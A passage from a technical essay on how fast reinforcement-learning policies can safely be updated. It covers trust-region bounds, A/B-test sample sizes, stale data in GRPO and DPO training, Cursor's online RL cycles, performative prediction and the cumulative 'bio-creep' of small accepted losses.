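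The table shows what happens when the drift is estimated more carefully. It assumes a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.01 for the whole response and at most 0.0001 at any token.

| How the bound limits the drift | Growth with length $T$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount at every token | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Does the same but stops at 1 | $T$, for long responses | 114 |
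| Adds up KL divergence, then converts it | $T^{1.5}$ | 35 |
| Uses the KL divergence of the whole response | $T$ | 8.2 |

The third method does better because KL divergences add up along a response and Pinsker's inequality uses the square root of their sum, so the drift grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the engineer also measures total variation distance directly and it is lower than Pinsker's inequality implies, the last figure can fall to 4.1.

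The bound of 8.2 is 400 times better than the classical one, but it is still useless in this example because the largest reward is 1. Reducing both KL figures tenfold would lower it to 0.82, which is still more than most single updates are likely to gain. Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses, but this holds only for policies closer together than those in their example.

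All these bounds also depend on the largest divergence at any token, which limiting the average doesn't control. Li and colleagues therefore drop a whole response from training if the divergence at any token exceeds a limit. This wastes more data as responses get longer. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the rule discards about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 34% of those with 4,096. The check also covers only the contexts in the batch, while the bounds use the maximum over every context that could arise.

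Some of the caution about length is misplaced because a change at one token can alter the context only of the tokens after it. In a 1,000-token response, that means 999 tokens for the first and none for the last. A single limit tight enough for the first token is needlessly tight for the rest. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes limits that start tight and relax as the response goes on, together with a budget for the divergence accumulated so far.

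Large networks can also need more data for each safe step. In the analysis by Papini and colleagues, the error in the estimated gradient grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a gradient of a given length, the batch needed for a safe step therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A policy with a million parameters would need a million times as many episodes as a policy with one, unless its gradient were longer.

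### Detecting a small gain

Suppose the engineer doesn't trust any bound and tests each new policy on live traffic against the old one. With the usual settings, she accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. Each policy then needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

observations, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome and Δ is the gain she wants to detect. (The 16 comes from $2\times(1.96+0.84)^2$, in which the two numbers correspond to the 5% and the 80%.)

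With a variance of 1, detecting a gain of 0.1 takes 1,600 observations per policy. If the same improvement is split into ten updates that each gain 0.01, each test takes 160,000 observations per policy, and all ten take 1.6 million. In general, splitting an improvement into $k$ equal parts and testing every part multiplies the number of observations by $k^3$. Testing only for harm doesn't reduce this number, since a loss of 0.01 is as hard to detect as a gain of 0.01.

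Measuring a 9% gain at the cooling plant took three months. By the same rule, measuring a 0.9% gain would take 25 years.

A service with millions of users can collect 160,000 observations quickly, but its tests may still need to run for a full week. Behaviour on many online services follows daily and weekly patterns, so *Tools for Online Experimentation*, a guide to live tests, recommends running them for complete days and, if possible, complete weeks. In its example, a test of nine full days that starts on a Friday afternoon covers five weekdays and four weekend days, which gives weekend users too much weight. If each test takes a week, ten tests in a row take ten weeks, however many users there are.

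The engineer can avoid most of this cost by pooling the tests. She deploys ten updates without testing them one by one, keeps a group of users on the original policy, and compares the tenth policy with the original. The expected gain is 0.1 again, so 1,600 observations per policy are enough. Three conditions have to hold:

- The untested policies in between must be safe enough to deploy, perhaps because a bound or a fallback limits the damage.
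- The gains must add up, instead of the later updates undoing the earlier ones.
- The original and the latest policy must run at the same time, so that outside changes affect both equally.

A pooled test of ten updates cannot show that every update helped, because a total gain of 0.1 could come from nine gains of 0.02 and one loss of 0.08. Users kept on the original policy for the comparison also miss the improvements until the test ends.

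### The cost of waiting

Slow learning also keeps users on a worse policy for longer. Suppose a better policy for the plant would save 100 kilowatt-hours a day, and each update needs 30 days of data. If the engineer reaches that policy in one update, the lost savings while she collects data are 3,000 kilowatt-hours. If she needs ten updates, each adding 10 kilowatt-hours a day to the savings, the lost savings are 16,500 kilowatt-hours.

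The smaller steps use the extra 13,500 kilowatt-hours, and she can compare that with the harm they prevent. If the single large update had a one-in-five chance of going wrong, and would then waste 500 kilowatt-hours a day for 30 days before anyone noticed, its expected damage would be 3,000 kilowatt-hours, much less than 13,500. If a bad update could also wreck a chiller, the smaller steps might easily be the better choice. Guarantees of monotonic improvement leave out this comparison because they ignore the losses from keeping the current policy and include only those from changing it.

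Cautious steps are a bigger drawback when the environment keeps changing. In the chilled-water example, suppose the daily saving per degree really does change by 40 kilowatt-hours with each degree, so that it is $40x$ at $x$ degrees from the best temperature. If the best temperature rises by 0.2 °C between updates, the setting falls behind until each step is also 0.2 °C, and the gap then stays constant.

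With a step size of 0.0125, the step matches the drift when the setting is 0.4 °C behind, and the plant wastes 3.2 kilowatt-hours a day just before each update. With a step size of 0.0025, the setting has to be 2 °C behind before the slope is steep enough for the step to match the drift, and the waste just before each update is 80 kilowatt-hours a day. Cutting the step size to a fifth makes the lag five times larger and the waste 25 times larger. Each of these updates still improves on the policy it replaces under that day's conditions.

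### Too little exploration

A policy learns about an action only if it sometimes takes that action. *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration* (Papini, Battistello and Restelli, 2020) studies this for policies that compute a setting and add random noise. In its analysis, the safe step size for the computed setting grows with the variance of the noise, so doubling the standard deviation allows steps four times as long. Longer steps are safe because the noise averages the return over neighbouring settings, and the slope of this average changes more gradually.

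Exploration noise usually lowers the return immediately and helps only later, so a method that judges each update by its immediate effect tends to cut the noise early. In simulations of cart-pole, ordinary gradient steps on the noise level always reduced it. Learning then became so unstable that the researchers had to use a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Keeping the noise fixed was no better, because a standard deviation of 5 was too noisy for the best return and 0.5 explored too little. The researchers' own method, which also accounts for how the noise affects the next step, settled on an intermediate level from either starting point. It reached the best performance, although it oscillated noticeably and had no guarantee.

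Small steps can also leave a policy stuck where two changes help only in combination. Suppose that running the cooling towers harder or slowing the pumps wastes 5 kilowatt-hours a day if done alone, but doing both saves 20. If $x$ and $y$ are the fractions of the two changes that have been made, the daily saving can be modeled as $-5x-5y+30xy$. At the start, both slopes are negative, so every gradient step moves away from the better policy. Even if the engineer makes both changes at the same rate, the plant saves nothing until she is more than a third of the way, so a rule that forbids any loss would stop her at the start.

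According to Papini and colleagues, Kakade and Langford had a related objection in 2002 and set gradient methods aside for lack of exploration, even though infinitely small gradient steps guarantee improvement.

### A chosen radius in place of a proven one

In practice, the most common response is to keep the form of the guarantee but drop its constants, as TRPO does by fixing a limit on the KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues could instead have kept the penalty from their theorem and reduced its coefficient, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that it is hard to find one coefficient that suits different problems, or even a single problem throughout training.

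The theorem concerns the maximum KL divergence across all situations, but limiting the divergence in every situation creates too many constraints to be practical. TRPO therefore limits the average. Schulman and colleagues report that this performed about as well in their experiments as limiting the maximum. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) gives 0.01 as an example limit and notes that limiting the average does not enforce the theoretical limit on the maximum.

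No theorem gives the radius of 0.01. *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (2020) says the choice of radius depends on how conservative the engineer wants to be. Newer theory has not removed the need for that choice. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a different guarantee but finds that its theoretical coefficients also often lead to very small steps, so it too uses a fixed KL limit.

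In the worked example, with a discount of 0.9, the proven step corresponded to a KL limit of about 0.000015, so a limit of 0.01 is about 640 times larger. If the largest advantage is 1 and the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every situation, the return can fall by at most 1.8 on a scale of 10. If only the average is at most 0.01, the change may be concentrated in a few situations, and the limit on the loss rises to 12.7. That is more than the whole scale, so the guarantee no longer rules out any loss.

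TRPO also drops a safeguard against noise. The error-adjusted step described earlier shrinks to zero when the data are too noisy, but TRPO's standard solution picks a direction and then lengthens the step until the estimated average KL divergence reaches the limit. A weak, unreliable gradient therefore changes behaviour as much as a strong one, so an engineer who uses a fixed limit needs a batch large enough to get the direction right.

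### More learning from each batch

A larger radius helps little if training stops before the model has learned what it can from the data. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) report in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* that training programs for language models usually take about four gradient steps or fewer on each batch. To see what this leaves unused, they collected responses to 1,000 prompts from each of two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and kept training on the same responses.

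The full benefit typically took dozens of steps to appear. In one experiment, performance had dropped after six steps, so stopping there would have made the batch look harmful. With many more steps, the policy drifted far from the one that had generated the responses, its own responses became far less varied and its performance stopped rising. Late in training, the probabilities of good and bad responses could both fall sharply. Tighter KL limits did not prevent this decline and only lowered the best score the policy reached.

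Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the divergence was unrelated to improvement at the task. Their method therefore uses each batch twice, first to train a copy of the policy with weak limits, and then to train the original to follow the copy's changes within a trust region. The final policy performed as well as the copy or better, with a much smaller KL divergence.

This suggests that a policy can often learn as much from a smaller update, if the divergence comes from changes that matter. The evidence so far comes from one preprint on mathematics problems. The method needs a second round of training and has no guarantee, and the copy is not always better than the original.

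### Allowing a bounded loss

An operator who wants to keep a guarantee can ask for a weaker one. In their 2020 paper, Papini and colleagues let the operator set the largest loss $C$ that a single update may cause. With exact gradients, the largest step size that respects this limit is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{L}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{2LC}{\|\nabla J\|^2}}\right)$$

If $C$ is zero, this is $2/L$, the longest step that cannot lower the return. In the chilled-water example, with a slope of 30 and an $L$ of 40, that step warms the water by 1.5 °C. Allowing a loss of up to 90 kilowatt-hours a day only doubles the warming, to 3 °C. For large allowances, the step grows with the square root of $C$, so a modest allowance cannot make up for an $L$ that is far too large.

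The cart-pole tests in that paper support this. The highest possible return was 1,000, and the allowed losses were 10, 100 and 1,000 per update. Only the allowance of 1,000 reached the best performance in a reasonable time, even though the researchers made the problem easier by ignoring the error in the estimated gradient. That allowance equals the highest possible return, so it rules out no loss and no longer describes an acceptable one. The formula was still useful for setting the step size, because the policy oscillated less than with the method that had no guarantee. Papini and colleagues suggest tuning the allowance by hand.

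The other option limits the loss relative to the first policy. The permitted loss starts at zero and grows with every improvement. In a simple control task, this option learned faster than strict monotonic improvement and reached the best performance in a reasonable time. However, as with any fixed baseline, a single update can undo everything gained so far.

The 2022 paper by Papini and colleagues proposes a compromise called the milestone constraint, which requires every new policy to reach at least a fraction λ of the best return so far. At λ = 1 this is slightly stricter than monotonic improvement, and lower values allow some loss without letting the policy fall far below its best. The looser guarantees in the cart-pole tests were milestone constraints with λ set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In the run they plotted, performance never fell below the required minimum.

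It is unclear how strict that floor was. By the paper's formula, λ = 0.1 sets the floor at 10% of the best return, but the discussion of the results puts it at 90%. If it was 10%, the test shows very little about safety, since almost any policy that learns at all would pass.

The rule also assumes that returns are positive. At the cooling plant, the return is minus the energy used. If the best policy so far uses 500 kilowatt-hours, a λ of 0.9 sets the floor at −450, so the next policy is allowed only if it uses at least 50 kilowatt-hours less. Before using the rule, the engineer would have to redefine the return, for example as the energy saved compared with the old hand-written rules.

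## Updating more often

Loosening the guarantee speeds up learning by letting each update do more harm. An engineer can instead keep updates small and make them more often, each time using data from the newest policy. The limit on change is then measured from that policy. In the earlier example of PPO's ratio limit, a token's probability needed 26 rounds of fresh data to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. That takes over two years at one round a month, but less than six days at one round every five hours.

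Splitting a step into smaller ones does not take more data in total. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of gradient estimates from single episodes. A step of size $\alpha$ based on $N$ episodes has a random error of about $\alpha\sigma/\sqrt N$. If the engineer splits it into $k$ steps of size $\alpha/k$, each based on $N/k$ new episodes, each step has an error of about $\alpha\sigma/\sqrt{kN}$. These $k$ errors are independent, so together they come to about $\alpha\sigma/\sqrt N$, the same as for the single step. The advantage of splitting is that the engineer estimates the gradient again for the current policy before each small step.

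This doesn't help an operator who wants a guarantee for each update separately. The estimated gradient still has to be longer than its possible error. With the confidence bound used earlier, that takes $d^2/\|\hat g\|^2$ episodes, whatever the step size. For the chilled water, with an estimated slope of 30, the minimum is 80 days of data at 95% confidence. The operator can't update more often than that, so smaller steps would only slow the learning.

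### What limits the rate

In each cycle, the operator collects a batch, waits for feedback, computes the change, tests the new policy and deploys it. The cooling plant produces only 300 records a day, so collecting the batch takes longest. A service with millions of users can fill a batch within hours, so one of the other stages takes longest.

If feedback arrives late, updating more often may hardly help. Suppose again that the daily saving per degree is $40x$ kilowatt-hours at $x$ degrees from the best water temperature. A step size of 0.0125 halves the gap at each update, provided the slope comes from the current setting. Now suppose the water starts 1 °C too cold and the slope is always three updates old. The setting overshoots to 1.25 °C too warm, swings back to 1.5 °C too cold, and keeps moving further out. With slopes that are $m$ updates old, the swings in this example die out only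 if

$$\alpha<\frac{2}{L}\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4m+2}\right)$$

With no delay this is $2/L$, the familiar limit for exact gradients. If feedback takes a week and the engineer updates weekly, $m$ is 1 and the limit is $1/L$. With daily updates, $m$ is 7 and the limit falls to $0.21/L$. Seven such steps add up to about $1.5/L$ a week, only about one and a half times the movement that a single weekly update allows. Hourly updates raise the total only to $1.6/L$.

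Testing is also hard to speed up. A live comparison that takes a full week doesn't fit into a daily update cycle, so operators who update often have to rely mainly on stored test problems.

### Two live systems at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates two models from its users' behaviour. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the first, which predicts a programmer's next edit.

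1. Whenever a user types or moves the cursor, the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. It handles over 400 million of these requests a day.
2. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
3. The training program estimates a gradient from these rewards and changes the model.
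4. Cursor deploys the new model and collects data for the next step.

If a user accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$. Training therefore favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and discourages the rest.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a version of its model and collect the next batch of data, which allows 12 to 16 cycles a day. It wants short cycles because the gradient formula is correct only for actions chosen by the policy being trained. After each update, the changed model has to serve users before Cursor has any such actions to train on.

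The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Suppose users previously accepted 40 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 60. In the same situations, the new model would show 79 suggestions, of which users would accept 40 and reject 39. These are the company's own figures. They compare two finished models, so they don't show how much the speed of the cycle contributed.

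The second system is Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. Its cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

1. The current version serves users, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the model's weights.
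4. Cursor runs the changed model on its test suites, including one called CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These figures also come from the company, whose post gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals, or number of updates between the versions compared.

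Composer 1.5 came out on 9 February, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), and *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026) dates the results to 26 March. At one version every five hours, Cursor could have made about 200 updates between those dates.

Suppose users originally kept 70% of edits, and the 2.28% rise is relative to that. By the earlier sample-size rule, detecting the whole gain would take about 13,000 edits per version, which a popular product can collect easily. If 100 equal updates produced the gain, detecting one update's contribution would take about 130 million edits per version. Cursor's regression tests can stop a badly damaged version, but they probably can't establish that each version is better than the last.

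Jackson and colleagues keep the data on-policy or nearly so because stale data would make training harder and more likely to strengthen a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that progress requires large batches. So Cursor could run shorter cycles only by attracting more traffic or accepting noisier gradients.

Short cycles may also make the data less representative. A five-hour batch comes from users who were working at that time, so one collected during the night in Europe comes mostly from other continents. Collecting more data in the same five hours wouldn't correct this.

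Feedback is likely to become the main constraint. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours before a user returns. Each response would then be more informative, because the user would judge finished work. But users would respond less often, and a five-hour cycle might end before much of its feedback had arrived.

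Deployment itself need not take long, even for a large model. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with engineers from Cursor and its infrastructure supplier, Fireworks, about Composer 2, the next version. Most of that model's reinforcement learning used simulated programming sessions, and training produced new weights every 5 to 15 minutes, 20 to 60 times as often as the live cycle. The weights fill a terabyte, and the engineers had to send each new set to computers around the world. Because a training step changes only some of the weights, they could send a file about 20 times smaller and rebuild an exact copy at the other end. (The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 followed in May.)

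### How fresh the data must be

Training only on perfectly fresh data wastes hardware. The simulated sessions for Composer 2 lasted five to ten minutes or longer, and the training computers would have stood idle while they ran. Fireworks' Dmytro Dzhulgakov estimates in the interview that training on slightly stale data loses perhaps a few percent, while waiting for fresh data leaves half the computing capacity unused.

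Old data are a problem mainly because the policy has changed since they were collected. If each gradient step moves at most 0.001 of the probability in any situation, the policy from 100 steps ago differs from the current one by at most 0.1 in total variation distance. With smaller steps, training can therefore use older data.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often the data need refreshing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the better one's probability relative to the worse one's, compared with a reference model. It doesn't need the responses' probabilities under the policy that generated them, so it can learn from any policy's output.

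Lanchantin and colleagues used one copy of the model to write responses and trained another copy on them. After every $s$ gradient steps, they updated the first copy with the trained weights. With $s=1$, training is online, and the latest weights produce every response. In offline training, they never updated the first copy, and they called anything in between semi-online. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems.

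| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline training achieved only about half the improvement of the other methods, but refreshing the data every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. The semi-online and online DPO runs differ by at most 1.7 points on Math500 and 3.7 on AMC23. Each score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points on Math500 and 4.3 to 5.3 on AMC23, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The standard errors reflect variation among 50 sampled solutions to each problem, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

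In the second task, the model answered open-ended requests and a reward model scored the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 53% after offline training, 82% with a refresh every ten steps and 83% with fresh data at every step. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts, the model went through the whole set about every 32 steps, so it would have trained on the same old responses about three times between refreshes.

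This weakens the case for frequent deployment as a way to learn faster. If 100 gradient steps on one set of responses teach a model as much as 100 steps with a refresh after each, the operator can deploy a hundredth as often without slowing learning. But the operator then deploys the combined change from all 100 steps without having observed any of the intermediate policies in live use. Frequent deployment might still be worthwhile because it lets the operator notice problems while the change is small.

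It is unclear how far the result extends beyond DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues tested GRPO only with fresh data, because they thought using it with stale data lacked a sound theoretical basis. Their DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. On the mathematics task, training faster or leaving the reference model fixed made it more likely that responses would shrink to almost nothing and performance would fall.

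### Tighter limits for stale tokens

Stale data can make GRPO unstable. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 31,000 mathematics problems. One group of processors generated responses while another trained the model and sent over new weights every $n$ steps. Ordinary GRPO remained stable for all 544 rounds with $n=1$, but collapsed at around step 429 with $n=8$. GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses one averaged ratio for each response, collapsed at around step 424.

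In one run with $n=8$, accuracy peaked near 34%, above the roughly 30% reached by the matching run with $n=1$, but then collapsed to about 14% by step 449. An operator who tested only the first few hundred steps might have concluded that the longer interval was better.

How stale a token is depends on more than the interval. The logarithm of a token's probability ratio is the sum of two parts, one from training since the response was written and one from the mismatch described earlier between the writing program and the training program. The mismatch can be especially large in a mixture-of-experts model like this one, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, because the two programs may choose different sub-networks for the same token.

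Yang and colleagues therefore adjust PPO's ratio limits according to the mismatch they observe. Their method, SAT, works as follows for single tokens:

1. Compute the log ratio of every token in the batch, and find the size $q$ that 90% of them don't exceed.
2. Leave the usual limits, 0.8 and 1.2, in place for those 90%.
3. For a token whose log ratio has a larger size $u$, multiply the permitted change by $1/(1+(u/q)^2)$ on the side where the ratio has already moved. Leave the other side alone, so that training can still bring the token back.

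Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and a token has a log ratio of 0.10, which makes its ratio 1.105. The factor is 1/5, so the upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If the token has a positive advantage, it no longer contributes to the gradient, whereas PPO would keep raising its probability.

The table shows the best percentage score each method reached on the 2024 AIME problems during training. Some runs also used R3, which makes the training program use the same sub-networks as the writing program.

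| Method | New weights every step | New weights every 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 30.17, then collapse |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46, then collapse |
| DPPO | 33.96 | 32.71 |
| GSPO with R3 | 34.00 | 33.13 |
| SAT with GSPO | 34.17 | 32.71 |
| SAT with GSPO and R3 | 35.83 | 34.79 |

In the four stable pairs of runs, the longer interval lowered the score by about one point in 34, which fits Dzhulgakov's estimate of a few percent. Three different remedies prevented the collapse, including DPPO, which limits how much probability is moved and ignores staleness.

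The evidence that SAT itself helps is weaker. Adding it to GSPO with R3 raised the score by 1.8 points with the short interval and 1.7 with the long one, but a method that works by handling stale data should help more when the data are staler. A gain of 1.7 points is also only about four more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each), and every score is the highest from its run.

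SAT's limits are also relative to each batch. If every log ratio doubled, $q$ would double too, and the multiplying factors would stay the same. SAT therefore singles out the worst tokens in a batch but can't detect when the whole batch is too old. An operator would need a separate limit for that, such as a maximum divergence from the policy that produced the data.

### When a deployment changes the users

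The newest data can still mislead if users respond to the update itself. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of a travel-time forecast. Suppose a route normally takes 30 minutes and rain adds 12. For each minute the forecast exceeds 30, enough drivers avoid the route to shorten the trip by half a minute.

A model trained before anyone saw its forecasts predicts that a trip on a rainy day will take 42 minutes. Many drivers stay away, and the trip takes 36. The engineers retrain the model, which now predicts 36, so more drivers come and the trip takes 39. The next forecasts are 39, 37.5 and 38.25, and they eventually settle at 38 minutes, which is how long the trip then takes. The final model is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces.

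Suppose engineers deploy two different models and fully retrain each on the resulting data. Let ρ be the largest share of the difference between the models that can remain afterward. In the traffic example ρ is 0.5, so the forecast's error halves with each retraining. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ρ is below 1, but may never settle if ρ is 1 or more.

The engineers can release the model after every gradient step, using one new observation each time (*greedy deploy*), or take many steps on data from one deployed model before releasing the next (*lazy deploy*). In the version of lazy deploy that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse, the number of observations before the next release grows as $k^h$, where $k$ counts the releases and the engineers choose $h$.

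To bring the average squared distance from the stable model down to δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of $1/\delta$ observations and as many deployments. Lazy deploy needs roughly $(1/\delta)^{(h+1)/h}$ observations and about $(1/\delta)^{1/h}$ deployments. The table gives these counts for δ = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

| Schedule | Deployments | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
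| Lazy, *h* = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, *h* = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, *h* = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Greedy deploy makes the best use of scarce data, while lazy deploy is better when data are plentiful and each release is burdensome, partly because users have to adapt to every new model.

The constants matter when users react strongly. The number of observations in the greedy bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)^2$, so it is 100 times larger at ρ = 0.9 than when users don't react. Each greedy step follows data that the previous step has changed, and near ρ = 1 most of the progress cancels out. Lazy deploy avoids this because the deployed model and its users stay the same while it trains, but it still needs enough releases for the initial error to shrink. At ρ = 0.9, reaching a squared error of 0.0001 takes about 44 releases, so the ten in the last row of the table would not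 be enough.

Simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues supported this. They first estimated an average that shifted in response to the published estimate. Greedy deploy did better when the shift was weak, and lazy deploy did better when it was strong. They then simulated a bank that predicts loan defaults while applicants alter their details to look creditworthy. Greedy deploy again did better when applicants could change little. When applicants could change far more than the theory covers, lazy deploy did much better, and waiting longer between releases helped further.

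The proofs assume that the loss has a single minimum and curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This is generally not true of neural networks, so for Composer the proofs can only suggest what might go wrong. Cursor's cycle is also much closer to lazy deploy than its speed suggests, because Cursor collects billions of tokens before each release.

A stable model can still be a poor one. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, and the prediction looks correct. The service can improve its score by learning what people like or by steering them towards what it already predicts. Retraining more often doesn't make it possible to tell which of these has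 happened, because all the new data come from people who have seen the recommendations.

The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to this case by treating the data as a mixture. A share $w$ comes from a source that the model doesn't affect but that may drift, and the rest comes from people who react to the model. Retraining multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most $(1-w)\rho$, so it can bring the model closer to the stable one even when ρ is above 1. With ρ = 1.5 and $w$ = 0.5, the factor is 0.75. But the stable model moves whenever the outside source drifts.

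Lee and Zrnic measure *regret*, the total extra loss compared with using the stable model at each moment. For full retraining, regret grows at most in proportion to the total distance that the stable model moves. Lazy deploy has a similar bound, with an added term for the limited data in each round. The bound for greedy deploy is weaker, and guarantees that the average regret per round goes to zero only if the stable model's movements shrink faster than $1/t$, where $t$ counts the rounds. Lee and Zrnic don't know whether greedy deploy is that much worse or whether a better proof would close the gap.

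The choice of step size is one likely cause. In the analysis, greedy deploy's steps shrink roughly as $1/t$, so after a thousand rounds it can barely follow a moving target. Lazy deploy starts again with large steps after every release. Keeping greedy deploy's step size constant would avoid this problem but increase random error.

Lee and Zrnic simulated credit scoring with full retraining and lazy deploy. When the outside source changed at random, regret was lower if the source's share faded quickly. A fixed source steadied the data, so regret was lower if it kept a large share.

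The theory may still overstate how well lazy deploy performs. In the theory, the outside world can change only between rounds, but lazy deploy collects more observations in each successive round, so its rounds get longer if traffic is constant. If users' needs change every week, a month-long round mixes data from four different situations, and some of the data are out of date before the engineers release an update.

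## How small losses add up over many updates

An operator who releases a new version every five hours must decide just as often whether the new version is good enough. Very small losses take too much data to detect, so any practical test lets some of them through. Even if each loss is too small to matter by itself, a hundred of them can seriously harm the system, although every version passed its test.

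### Limits on each update and on the total

Suppose returns are positive and the operator accepts any update that loses at most a fraction ε of the current return. This is a limit on each update:

$$J(\theta_{k+1})\ge(1-\epsilon)\,J(\theta_k)$$

If each update can lower the return by at most a fraction $\epsilon$, the return after $K$ updates is guaranteed only to be at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$ times its starting value. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the return can fall by 4.9% over 10 updates and by 39% over 100. Cursor updates Composer every five hours, and at that rate 100 updates take about three weeks.

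Losing 0.5% at every update is the worst case. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose 0.5%, the changes would mostly cancel, and after 100 updates the return would typically be within about 5% of where it started. Losses add up when something pushes every update the same way, such as a reward that leaves out part of what users need, or a company that keeps trading a little quality for lower running costs.

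A limit on the total change compares every new version with one trusted version, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed:

$$J(\theta_k)\ge(1-E)\,J(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

If $E$ is 5% and every update loses the full 0.5%, the tenth update passes with a total loss of 4.9%, but the eleventh fails because it would bring the total to 5.4%. By the earlier sample-size rule, detecting a total loss of 4.9% takes about 1/96 as many observations as detecting a single loss of 0.5%. To guarantee a total loss of at most 5% over 100 updates using only a limit on each update, the operator would have to cut the tolerance to 0.05%, and each test would need about 100 times as much data.

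Limits on divergence have the same weakness. KL divergence can even grow faster than the number of updates, because for small changes it is roughly proportional to the square of the size of the change. Ten equal changes in the same direction, each with a KL divergence of 0.0005, produce a combined divergence of about 0.05, 100 times that of a single change.

A limit on total divergence also restricts improvement, since the best policy may be far from the trusted one. The operator therefore has to choose a new trusted version from time to time. If she does this after every update, she limits the size of each update but not the total divergence. A minimum performance requirement lets the policy keep improving, but it protects only what the trusted version could already do.

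### Bio-creep

In medicine, researchers call this effect *bio-creep*. A new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects may deserve approval even if it works slightly less well, so a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse than the existing drug by no more than a set margin. Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. A drug that cures 75% is just acceptable. If that drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a drug that cures 70% is acceptable too, and after four such approvals the standard treatment cures 60%.

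Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because manufacturers can change it so easily. They studied rules for automatically approving updates to diagnostic software. The two main measures of such software's accuracy are sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They define an update as acceptable relative to an older version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on the other. They used a margin of 5 points in their simulations.

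A chain of acceptable updates can end in a version with lower sensitivity and lower specificity than the original. Suppose both start at 80%. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second does the reverse. Each update is acceptable relative to the version before it, but together they lower both measures to 78.75%.

Feng and colleagues compared these rules:

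- Never update the original version.
- Approve every update.
- Approve an update if it tests as acceptable relative to the original.
- Approve it if it tests as acceptable relative to the latest approved version.
- Approve it if it tests as acceptable relative to every version approved so far.

The last rule limits the total loss as well as the loss from each update. However many updates there are, no approved version can score more than 5 points below the best earlier score on either measure, unless a test result is wrong.

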